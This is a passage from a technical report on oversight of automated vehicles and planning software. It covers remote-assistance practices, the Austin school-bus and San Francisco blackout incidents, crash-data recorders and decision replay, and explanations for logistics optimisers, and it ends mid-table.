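DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains that European Union Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles lets a remote intervention operator do what an operator on board could do, but forbids the remote operator to drive the vehicle.

### What five companies allow their staff to do

Tesla gives its remote staff the most authority. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. Karen Steakley of Tesla writes that this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker.

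| Company | What remote staff may do | Limit on moving the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths and prompt a short move onto the shoulder | 2 mph, at fixed steering angles |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No remote driving |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No remote driving |
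| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No remote driving |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car and drive it as a last resort | Can take control at up to 2 mph, then drive at up to 10 mph |

The speed limits matter because they reduce how far the car travels before a remote driver can brake. If a signal takes 0.3 seconds each way and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, 2.1 seconds pass between a hazard appearing and the brakes responding. In that time the car travels 9.4 metres at 10 mph and 1.9 metres at 2 mph. Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay, so outsiders cannot calculate the real distances. The car may also brake by itself, since Steakley writes that all remote actions take place within a validated "safety envelope".

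| Company | Location of staff | Driving licence | Reported signal delay | If the connection or the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad, one way | The car looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | None given | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
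| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not described in its letter |
| Zoox | More than one US centre | US | 333 ms at worst | The car can pull over without help |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, for at least three years | None given | It checks the connection before accepting direct control, but its letter does not describe a later loss |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the differences in delay as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a stopped car is waiting for an answer, because the agent needs several seconds to look and respond. An agent abroad may also be less familiar with American roads, which seems a better reason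 for concern than the extra delay. McNamara replies that overseas agents train on local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies.

All five companies describe their training in some detail. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request. They requalify every six months and lose their certification at once if they make a mistake. May Mobility's agents train first in simulations, then with live vehicles away from public roads, and finally on public roads under supervision. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck operators. Zoox adds training when its tools change or its service area grows. Tesla's staff train in classrooms and behind the wheel, and team leads test them on simulated cases before they start work.

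Working conditions vary more than training does. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's shifts last seven and three-quarter hours, with a lunch break plus a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies reports how often staff answer wrongly near the end of a shift, so it isn't possible to tell whether longer shifts lead to more errors.

The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including a visit of several days to one centre. According to McNamara, the audit confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow an industry guide to remote assistance. This is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but it concerns procedures, not the accuracy of the remote assistants' answers.

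### The missing intervention rates

Markey had also asked how often remote staff intervene and how often their input changes a vehicle's plan. All seven companies, including Motional and the driving-software company Nuro, refused to disclose this.

McNamara calls Waymo's figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. He also argues that little can be learned about the ADS from the raw number of requests, because the ADS sends some requests when it could confidently proceed and resolves most of them before an agent answers. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility objects that rates change as the technology improves and that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Aurora's Interiano writes that the frequency varies and offers a private briefing on operational details. Nuro cites security, privacy and commercial confidentiality, and Tesla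 cites trade secrets. The letters from Motional and Zoox give neither a rate nor a reason for leaving it out.

Raw counts of requests for remote assistance can mislead, because a cautious car that often asks for confirmation could be safer than one that seldom asks and sometimes guesses wrong. This is a reason to publish better figures, such as the number of remote answers per 1,000 miles, the share that changed the car's plan and the share that were wrong. Regulators could set common definitions to make these figures comparable.

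Motional did publish one trend, a fall in the share of remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles, from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. Wempe presents this as a sign of progress, and the cars probably have become better at passing obstacles, but the share doesn't show whether they need less help overall. If obstacle requests went from 900 out of 1,000 to 600 out of 10,000, their share would fall from 90 to 6 per cent while total requests rose tenfold.

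### The school bus in Austin

Without error rates, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a wrong answer like the one in Austin happens once in a thousand requests or once in a million. The NTSB's preliminary account describes how that error happened. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, the westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus showing its stop signals to stop and stay stopped.

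The Waymo car came from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane next to it before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally.

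Waymo had already repaired a fault that made its cars pass school buses, but that fault did not involve an agent. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

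In both failures, a bystander would have seen the car stop for a bus and then pass it. The fix for the first was to make the car prioritize staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. That change could not correct a false answer from a person, so the second failure needs a different fix.

### What the agent should have seen

The preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen. A still image would have been poor evidence because it can capture flashing lights while they are dark. Several seconds of video would show the flashes, and a close view of the side of the bus would show the stop arms. The agent also needed to know why the car had stopped and which signals it had already detected.

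The prompt could also have been worded better. It covered the right issue, because the car's duty to stay stopped depended on the answer, but it combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, each with the option "cannot tell", would make a mistake easier to spot. The screen could also show the consequence of the answer, for example "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus."

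Four other cars drove past the bus before the agent answered. The agent may have concluded from this that the signals were off, though the NTSB has not reported whether the agent saw those cars.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information and whether the agent held a US driving licence. A delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the error, because the car was stopped and the stop arms stayed out. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff with Philippine licences doesn't explain it either.

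### What a power to reject advice is worth

All seven companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Nalevanko writes that a Zoox robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But an ADS can check guidance only against what its sensors and software detect. It can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. If it requests help because it can't determine whether a bus is showing its signals, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

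A calculation shows how much can depend on one answer. Suppose the ADS estimates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are on. Agents wrongly answer "No" in 2 per cent of cases when the signals are on, and correctly answer "No" in 98 per cent of cases when they are off. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

or about 16 per cent. The agent is right 98 per cent of the time, yet a car that drove on after every "No" would pass an active school bus in nearly one such case out of six. These figures are invented, and the ADS in Austin may have been much less certain that the signals were on.

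Asking a second agent would help if the two made mistakes independently. In the example, a second "No" would then reduce the chance to about 0.4 per cent. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake, so the second should see a different camera view or a longer recording.

Developers can also require stricter checks for answers that would do more harm if wrong. An agent who wrongly tells a car to stay behind a school bus delays it by perhaps a minute, but wrongly telling it to go may cause it to hit a child. The car could therefore accept "stay" from one agent, but require its own sensors to confirm that the stop arms have folded in before it accepts "go". Some cars would then wait behind buses with a broken stop arm until a supervisor released them.

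The incident in Austin is good evidence that a car's ability to reject advice does not protect it against incorrect information. The path past the bus may have been free of obstacles, so the incident is not evidence that Waymo's cars fail to reject dangerous paths.

### The investigations since January

NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the agency has since added an incident of 25 March 2026 to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and points out that NTSB can make recommendations to the whole industry but can't order anyone to follow them.

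NHTSA has more power. On 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's November 2025 update had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

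An absence of citations suggests improvement but doesn't prove that the violations have stopped. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Where buses have no cameras, someone has to see the car pass and report it. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claims that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and perform better than human drivers. Koopman, however, puts their violation rate at perhaps ten times the human rate, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, and doing the same for human drivers on the same streets.

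### The San Francisco blackout

The agent in Austin answered a request from only one car, but a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes a day when the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but they may also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at the same time that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller.

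According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

These figures are consistent with Waymo's, because one car can cross several dark junctions and then stall at the next. Dividing 1,500 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate. The city's figures are the better measure of harm, because a stalled car can block an ambulance however many junctions it has already crossed correctly.

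Before Waymo published its account, Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion they received. Smith also suspected that companies in the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive. Waymo's mention of a backlog supports this last explanation but does not rule out the others for particular cars.

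Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help qualifies as SAE level 4, which requires the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better description if the car pauses where no human driver would. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition. Stopping is safer for the passengers than entering a junction blindly, but it can seriously endanger someone waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking.

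At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles it had for each remote agent. McNamara had also treated the ratio as confidential in a letter to Markey two weeks earlier, but the letter included figures of over 3,000 vehicles in the fleet and about 70 agents on duty at any time. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once and the numbers may have been different in December.

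### A hypothetical queue

One agent for 43 vehicles may be plenty on a normal day and far too few in a blackout. The number of agents kept busy is

A = N × r × t / 3,600

where N is the number of vehicles, r is the number of requests each vehicle sends per hour and t is the time an agent spends on each answer, in seconds.

This example uses Waymo's approximate fleet and staff numbers, but the other figures are invented. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The requests keep 25 agents busy on average, so a staff of 70 has plenty of spare capacity. If every vehicle sends five requests an hour, there is enough work for 125 agents. The 70 agents can answer only 8,400 of the 15,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 6,600 requests an hour.

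The backlog would grow more slowly and then level off if each vehicle stopped until it received an answer, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. It would level off with 1,680 vehicles still driving, because at five requests an hour each they would send 8,400 an hour, as many as the agents could answer. The other 1,320 vehicles, or 44 per cent of the fleet, would be standing still at any moment, each for about nine minutes per request. Most of the queue would form in the first half hour.

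The queue could be shorter in practice, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests without an answer. It could also be longer, because a blackout affects one city and not the whole fleet, so the cars there may send far more than five requests an hour. Agents also need a certificate for each type of request, and fewer than 70 may be qualified to deal with dark junctions. A stalled car can also block others, which then need help.

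### Remedies and what they cost

Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of confirmations. It planned to give its cars information about local power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. In the example, 70 agents could keep up if each vehicle sent no more than 2.8 requests an hour instead of five. However, people would no longer check some of the cars' decisions. A company can estimate how much this matters by counting, in its own records, how often an agent's answer at a dark junction prevented a mistake. If agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, little would be lost by no longer asking them.

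Faster answers would have the same effect on the queue. The 70 agents could handle 15,000 requests an hour if they spent 16.8 seconds on each instead of 30. Waymo measures its agents by both correctness and handling time. Pressure to answer quickly would be risky if agents had too little time to check whether a school bus's lights were flashing.

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. SFCTA reports that, since the blackout, Waymo has created a triage-type system for operational problems. A car in front of a fire station should come before one in a side street, even if the request from the side street arrived earlier. Triage does not reduce the total load, so less urgent cars wait longer. The software also has to identify which cars are blocking others. Smith observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were in each other's way, and treating every car as a separate case could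 leave all of them stuck.

More staff would shorten the wait without removing any checks. In the example, Waymo would need more than 125 agents on duty to keep up with five requests an hour, but only 25 of them would be busy at normal times. A company could not hire the extra agents after an outage began, because training alone takes about 60 days at Motional. It could instead train other employees and call them in for emergencies, but they would get little practice with live requests and would start work under the worst conditions.

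A company can also take vehicles off the road. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works best before a queue forms, although some passengers then have to wait or travel another way. During the blackout, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. A fleet-wide stop prevents new requests, but each car still needs a safe place to park and a route to it through blocked streets. People may also depend on the cars to get home when a blackout has stopped other transport.

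UN negotiators may make some of these remedies mandatory. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom suggests considering requirements for how an automated driving system must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Manufacturers would then have to show how their vehicles behave without that support, for example at a dark junction.

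## Recording and reconstructing a decision

The public record of the Austin school-bus incident includes the query the car sent to a remote agent and the agent's answer. These help to explain why the car drove on, but not why it needed the agent's help. To explain that, an investigator would also need the camera images and the software's list of what it had detected. Such data can be lost within moments unless a recorder saves them.

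### What has to be stored

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Mode and control changes | Whether the ADS, a person in the vehicle or a remote driver was driving |
| Sensor data | What the cameras, radar and lidar picked up |
| Detected objects | How the software interpreted that data, including wrong classes and positions |
| Planned path and rejected alternatives | Whether the car followed its plan, and what else it considered |
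| Software version, network weights and map | Which system to rerun |
| Remote messages | What the car asked, what the agent answered and when the answer arrived |
| Timestamps | The order of events and the time between them |

The software version is easy to overlook. A company may have updated its whole fleet by the time an investigator starts work. If an engineer replays the crash with the newer version and it brakes correctly, the engineer could wrongly conclude that a sensor failed during the crash.

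### Crash recorders and DSSADs

A crash recorder, or event data recorder (EDR), stores physical data about a collision, such as the car's speed and braking in the last few seconds. The UN regulation on these recorders, as published by the European Union, covers cars and vans. It excludes the location, date and time of the crash and any information about the driver.

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether a person or the automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and what the ADS did. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it must keep time-stamped records of events, such as when the ADS was switched on or off, left its permitted operating conditions or responded to a failure. Around a triggering event such as a collision, it must also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. TRL notes that this record can settle who is liable.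 In Great Britain, if it shows that the ADS was in control, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible, not the user-in-charge.

A crash recorder can miss a collision with a pedestrian altogether. It typically saves data when an airbag inflates or when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Suppose a car weighing 2,000 kg hits a 60 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the two then move at the same speed. The impact slows the car by

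30 × 60/2,060 = 0.9 km/h

Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.15 seconds reduces speed by another 4.3 km/h, so the total is still well below the threshold. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal to capture collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and to take readings more often. The expert group chose ten readings a second over two, although the industry objected to the burden. At the higher rate, a car moving at 20 m/s travels two metres between readings instead of ten.

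Recorders in lorries can save data even when there has been no crash. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, two associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger. They prefer a detected collision, combined with an airbag-type signal or a new independent trigger.

An automated vehicle may need both a crash recorder and a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and negotiators are still working out where the two overlap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) adapts the crash-recorder rules to vehicles that an automated driving system (ADS) can drive, but continues to exclude location, date and time. An investigator would have to get the time of the crash from the DSSAD or another source.

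### What the UN rules will record

The recording duties in UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 include camera images. Early drafts left open whether images were compulsory, but in April 2026 negotiators agreed to require them in both drafts, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

Seven seconds of images before a crash would have covered the approach in Tempe, where the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but can be too short for a failed handover. *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026), a paper from the British government's Department for Transport (DfT), describes a crash in which the first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, before a third told the driver to put their hands on the wheel. If a crash happened as the third alert began, the images would start six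 seconds after the first alert began. The event log might still show when each alert started, but there would be no images of the road when the first two began.

The images may also lack detail. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference abstract, describes the resolution needed as an open question. According to the abstract, the visual record is likely to consist mainly of camera images because of the volume of data. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view, its image covers a width of about 46 metres at a distance of 40 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide would then take up about seven pixels in an image 640 pixels wide, which may show that someone was there but not which way they were facing. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the pedestrian would take up about 21 pixels.

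None of these records contains the model's reasoning. The DSSAD summaries mention sensor data and detected objects, but not the intermediate values a network computes between receiving an image and choosing a path, or the scores of the paths it rejected. An investigator could see a pedestrian in the images and in the object list and still not know why the planner maintained the car's speed. A car that generates text explanations of its decisions could store them in little space, but they may not describe what caused those decisions.

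The triggers also leave out some events. Nobody crashed in Austin, so a recorder that reacts only to collisions would have kept no images of the bus. The expert group has left near misses to a second phase of its work, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group has also not decided whether storage must withstand fire. Storing the data outside the vehicle would protect it from a fire, but only if the car could send it in time.

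According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed problems in the UN texts in October 2026, including that they do not provide for recording remote termination. If a company disables the ADS remotely and a lorry hits the car after it stops in a motorway lane, an investigator with no record of the command could mistake the stop for a software fault. In a separate paper, the UK asks what the recorder should keep after a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition.

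### Replaying the decision

An engineer first has to put the logs on a common clock. Suppose the company's server shows that an agent sent an answer at 12:00:05.0, but the car's log shows it arriving at 12:00:04.9. The answer can't have arrived before it was sent, so the clocks disagree. If the signal takes 0.25 seconds, the server's clock is 0.35 seconds ahead of the car's. A car at 15 m/s travels more than five metres in that time, so an engineer who doesn't correct the difference could get wrong whether the car moved before or after it received the answer.

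The motorway rules in UN Regulation 157 require timestamps to be accurate only to within a second, although the record must preserve the order of events. To reconstruct a decision, engineers therefore often need a more precise log from the manufacturer, or an event that several sensors recorded, such as the jolt of a collision.

The engineer then loads the software version and map that the car was using and feeds in the recorded sensor data. The replay should produce the same object list and path as the car did. If it does not, something is missing from the record, and further tests on the replay would be unreliable. Small timing differences can change the result, because the modules run in parallel and an image may reach the planner slightly earlier or later. A model such as Alpamayo, which starts from random noise, must also be given the same noise.

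Once the replay matches, the engineer changes one input or module output at a time. Suppose a car at 15 m/s did not slow for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in its lane. The results differ depending on which module failed:

| Replay | If perception failed | If planning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, unchanged | The list places her on the pavement, and the car keeps its speed | The list places her in the lane, and the car keeps its speed |
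| Her true position entered in the list | The car brakes | The car keeps its speed |
| Higher penalty for collisions in the planner | The car keeps its speed | The car brakes |

The engineer also has to check whether braking would have prevented the collision. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have travelled 3 metres before braking and about 16 metres while braking, so it would have stopped 11 metres short of her. If she had been only 15 metres ahead, the car would still have hit her at about 7.5 m/s. In that case, the perception error would explain why the car did not brake, but only part of her injuries.

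Recorded images show the road from where the real car was, so they become less useful as soon as the replayed car behaves differently. A replay can show that the car would have started to brake, but an engineer needs a simulation to work out what would have happened next.

Some crashes have more than one cause, as in Tempe, where the software both misjudged the woman's path and delayed its response. If two faults can each prevent braking, the vehicle will still fail to brake when only one is corrected, and an engineer who tests them separately may wrongly rule out both. The replays should therefore also test changes in combination.

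### Why end-to-end models are harder to diagnose

An end-to-end driving model may have no object list for the engineer to correct. The engineer can instead edit the camera images, as counterfactual methods do, for example by making a pedestrian in dark clothes brighter. If the car then brakes, the engineer learns that the change affects the decision, but not whether the network originally missed the pedestrian (a perception error) or detected her and gave her too little weight (a planning error).

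Some end-to-end models produce an object list, but correcting it does not change the car's decision if the planner relies on other activations in the network. An engineer can copy those activations, one group at a time, from a replay in which the car braked into one in which it did not. If copying a group makes the car brake, that group contains information that affects the decision. But the same activations may represent both where a pedestrian is and how the car should respond.

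Repairs are also harder to confirm in an end-to-end model. In a modular system, an engineer can correct one rule and leave the rest of the software unchanged. Retraining an end-to-end model can change millions of weights, so even if the new version brakes, the engineer may not know whether the suspected fault caused the crash.

Japan's October 2026 paper to the UN working group raises the same concerns about reproducibility and root causes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also says that end-to-end models respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on high-definition maps. Japan wants the group to discuss the issues before considering specific rule changes.

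Better records could solve much of the reproducibility problem. A manufacturer that keeps the weights, the full inputs, the random numbers and the processing order can usually repeat the calculation. The cause of the decision may remain unknown, because an exact replay produces the same path and the same unexplained numbers. A storage requirement would still be worthwhile, since nobody can test possible causes without an exact replay.

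### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her and stopped. It then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

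The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and its January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had not tracked the woman's position accurately. At impact it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it registered a side collision. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions, and it began to do so. Her legs were visible to one of its side cameras, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

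To test whether the car moved because its software registered a "side collision", an engineer could replay the event with "frontal collision" instead and check whether the car stays where it is. Cruise's recall notice of November 2023 supports this explanation, as it attributes the movement to the collision-detection software, which Cruise changed in 950 vehicles.

The crash involved a weakness in the design as well as a perception error. The car had just hit a person and was no longer tracking her position, yet its rules allowed it to move. A rule requiring the car to stay put until someone had checked under it would have protected her even though the software had misclassified the collision. A stopped car can block an ambulance, but after a collision with a person, moving the car is much more dangerous than leaving it in place.

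The recording showed the dragging, but Cruise's early accounts left it out. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the car moved off again. On 3 October, Cruise staff met regulators and tried to play them a longer video. Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that the staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

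Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. The firm was working for Cruise, so this conclusion should be treated with some caution. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

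To correct that report, the regulators needed to receive the complete recording directly, early enough to compare it with what the company told them. Making the recorder more capable would not have corrected the report.

### Who may obtain the data

The UN guidance deals mainly with how to read the data. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, people must be able to retrieve DSSAD data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. The vehicle's display must show when the automated feature was switched on and off, although data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. National law still determines who may have the data, so the interface alone does not give an injured pedestrian the right to retrieve it.

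In the United States, a 2015 federal law says the data in a crash recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent, a court order or another legal ground, such as a federal safety investigation, to access it. This protects private motorists, but a robotaxi usually belongs to the company whose software is under investigation, so that company also owns the recorder's data. The law does not cover the much larger logs that companies keep on their servers.

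The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned NHTSA that DSSAD data, safety cases and incident reports would together create an extensive body of evidence for use in American civil lawsuits, and asked for limits on the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. There is a case for protecting those analyses, because engineers may write less frankly if every doubt can be used against their employer. The case for protecting sensor data and control logs is much weaker, because they record what happened and the injured person usually can't get that information anywhere else.

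A lawsuit over a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how hard crash data can be to get. In April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo asked for the data the car had saved about the collision, but Tesla said it did not have them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found traces showing that it had sent the file to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla then located its copy. The company denied deliberately withholding the data.

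In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the new DSSAD rules would not have applied to the car. Even in a vehicle the rules do cover, a standard interface is of little use if the car deletes its own copy of the data after uploading it. The injured person then has to know that the company's servers hold a copy before they can ask a court to order its release.

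## Explaining and overriding logistics plans

A planner who doubts a delivery route can question and change it before the van leaves. The software proposes a plan, and the planner accepts it or changes part of it. If the planner changes something, the software recalculates the rest. For example, a dispatcher might move an urgent order to another van, or a stock planner might raise an order from 73 units to 100.

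The recalculation matters because one change can upset the rest of the plan. If the dispatcher moves an order to a second van, that van may reach its last customer too late. The software may then fix the delay by moving a third order, which the dispatcher had already checked. The software should list everything that has changed and let the dispatcher lock the parts that must stay. Each lock also needs an end date, or a customer who needed one early delivery will keep getting priority in later plans.

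### Why not serve customer C first?

In an invented example, a van serves three customers, A, B and C. The drive from the depot takes 12 minutes to A, 16 to B and 15 to C. The drive from A to C takes 10 minutes, from C to B 14 and from A to B 20. Each drive takes the same time in either direction. A accepts deliveries only in the first 20 minutes. Ignoring unloading time, the optimiser proposes visiting A, then C, then B, and returning to the depot. To explain why C is not first, the optimiser can solve the problem again with C first and report the difference.

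| | Proposed route: A, C, B | Best route with C first: C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 52 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Arrival at A | Minute 12 | Minute 25, five minutes too late |
| Arrival at B | Minute 36 | Minute 45 |
| Arrival at C | Minute 22 | Minute 15 |

The answer to the planner is that serving C first adds nine minutes and misses A's delivery window, but gets C its goods seven minutes sooner. If A agrees by telephone to wait, the only remaining drawback is the extra nine minutes. An optimiser that treats the window as absolute would report only that no valid route starts with C. That would be true but less useful, because the planner could not see that the only obstacle was a delivery window A might agree to relax.

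*RouteExplainer* (2024) describes a method that lets a user ask why a route goes from B to C at a certain step instead of to D. The software generates the route that goes to D and calculates the differences between the two routes. A language model can then turn those differences into sentences.

The comparison depends on how good the search is. Every route that starts with C was also available to the first search, so if the second search finds a shorter route, such as one of 50 minutes, the first plan was not the best. Part of a nine-minute gap can also come from luck in the search. This is a practical concern even for small problems. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025), which explains a plan's cost and some of its decisions in terms of the inputs, used a solver on a problem with 16 customers and four vehicles. The solver searched for five seconds and did not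 prove that its answer was the best. Giving both searches the same time makes the comparison fairer.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint is binding when the plan reaches its limit. Its shadow price is how much the total cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. Suppose a company has to ship 100 pallets. Its own lorries carry 80 of them at €10 each, and an outside carrier takes the other 20 at €25 each. The lorries' capacity is binding, and its shadow price is €15, because with one more place the company could move a pallet from the carrier to a lorry. After 20 extra places the shadow price drops to zero, since no pallets are left to move.

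In the route example, the van reaches A eight minutes before it closes, and the proposed route would be the shortest even if A never closed. A's closing time is therefore not binding, but it is one of the two reasons against serving C first. A list of binding constraints would omit it, so a planner who asks about serving C first needs the second search.

Shadow prices also work badly when a decision comes in whole units. With 103 parcels and vans that hold 50, the company needs three vans. One more place in each van changes nothing, because two vans would then hold only 102 parcels. With a second extra place in each, two vans are enough. No single price per place describes this, so the optimiser has to solve the problem again with the new limit.

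The planner can also ask for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the other plan the best one. In the example, serving C first would tie with the proposed route if the drive from the depot to C took six minutes instead of 15, and the van would then reach A in time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) calculates such changes. In one of its examples, an item was unattractive for the best solutions despite its very good ratio of cost to weight, so a planner who used that ratio as a rule of thumb would have misjudged the item.

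### Explaining a learned forecast

A neural network that predicts demand has no list of constraints to relax, but a planner can change an input and run it again. The result shows how the forecast depends on that input, which may differ from how customers would respond to the change. Suppose the forecast falls from 160 units to 130 when the planner removes a promotion. The network's estimate of the promotion's effect is then 30 units. If all past promotions ran in December, some of those 30 units may really be Christmas sales, in which case a promotion in March would bring in fewer.

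For this reason, a planner also needs to see how earlier forecasts turned out. A planner can act on a note that the last ten promotion forecasts were on average 20 per cent too high, but not on an attribution map of the network's inputs. Forecast errors pass straight into the order. With the stock rule and figures from the first section, a forecast 30 units too high raises the order from 43 units to 73.

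### When planners change the forecast

Companies can check whether a planner's changes improved a forecast by comparing the system's original figure and the planner's figure with actual demand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

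*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) on four companies, gives the errors as a percentage of actual demand. The averages exclude the most extreme values.

| Planners' change | Median error, before and after | Average error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
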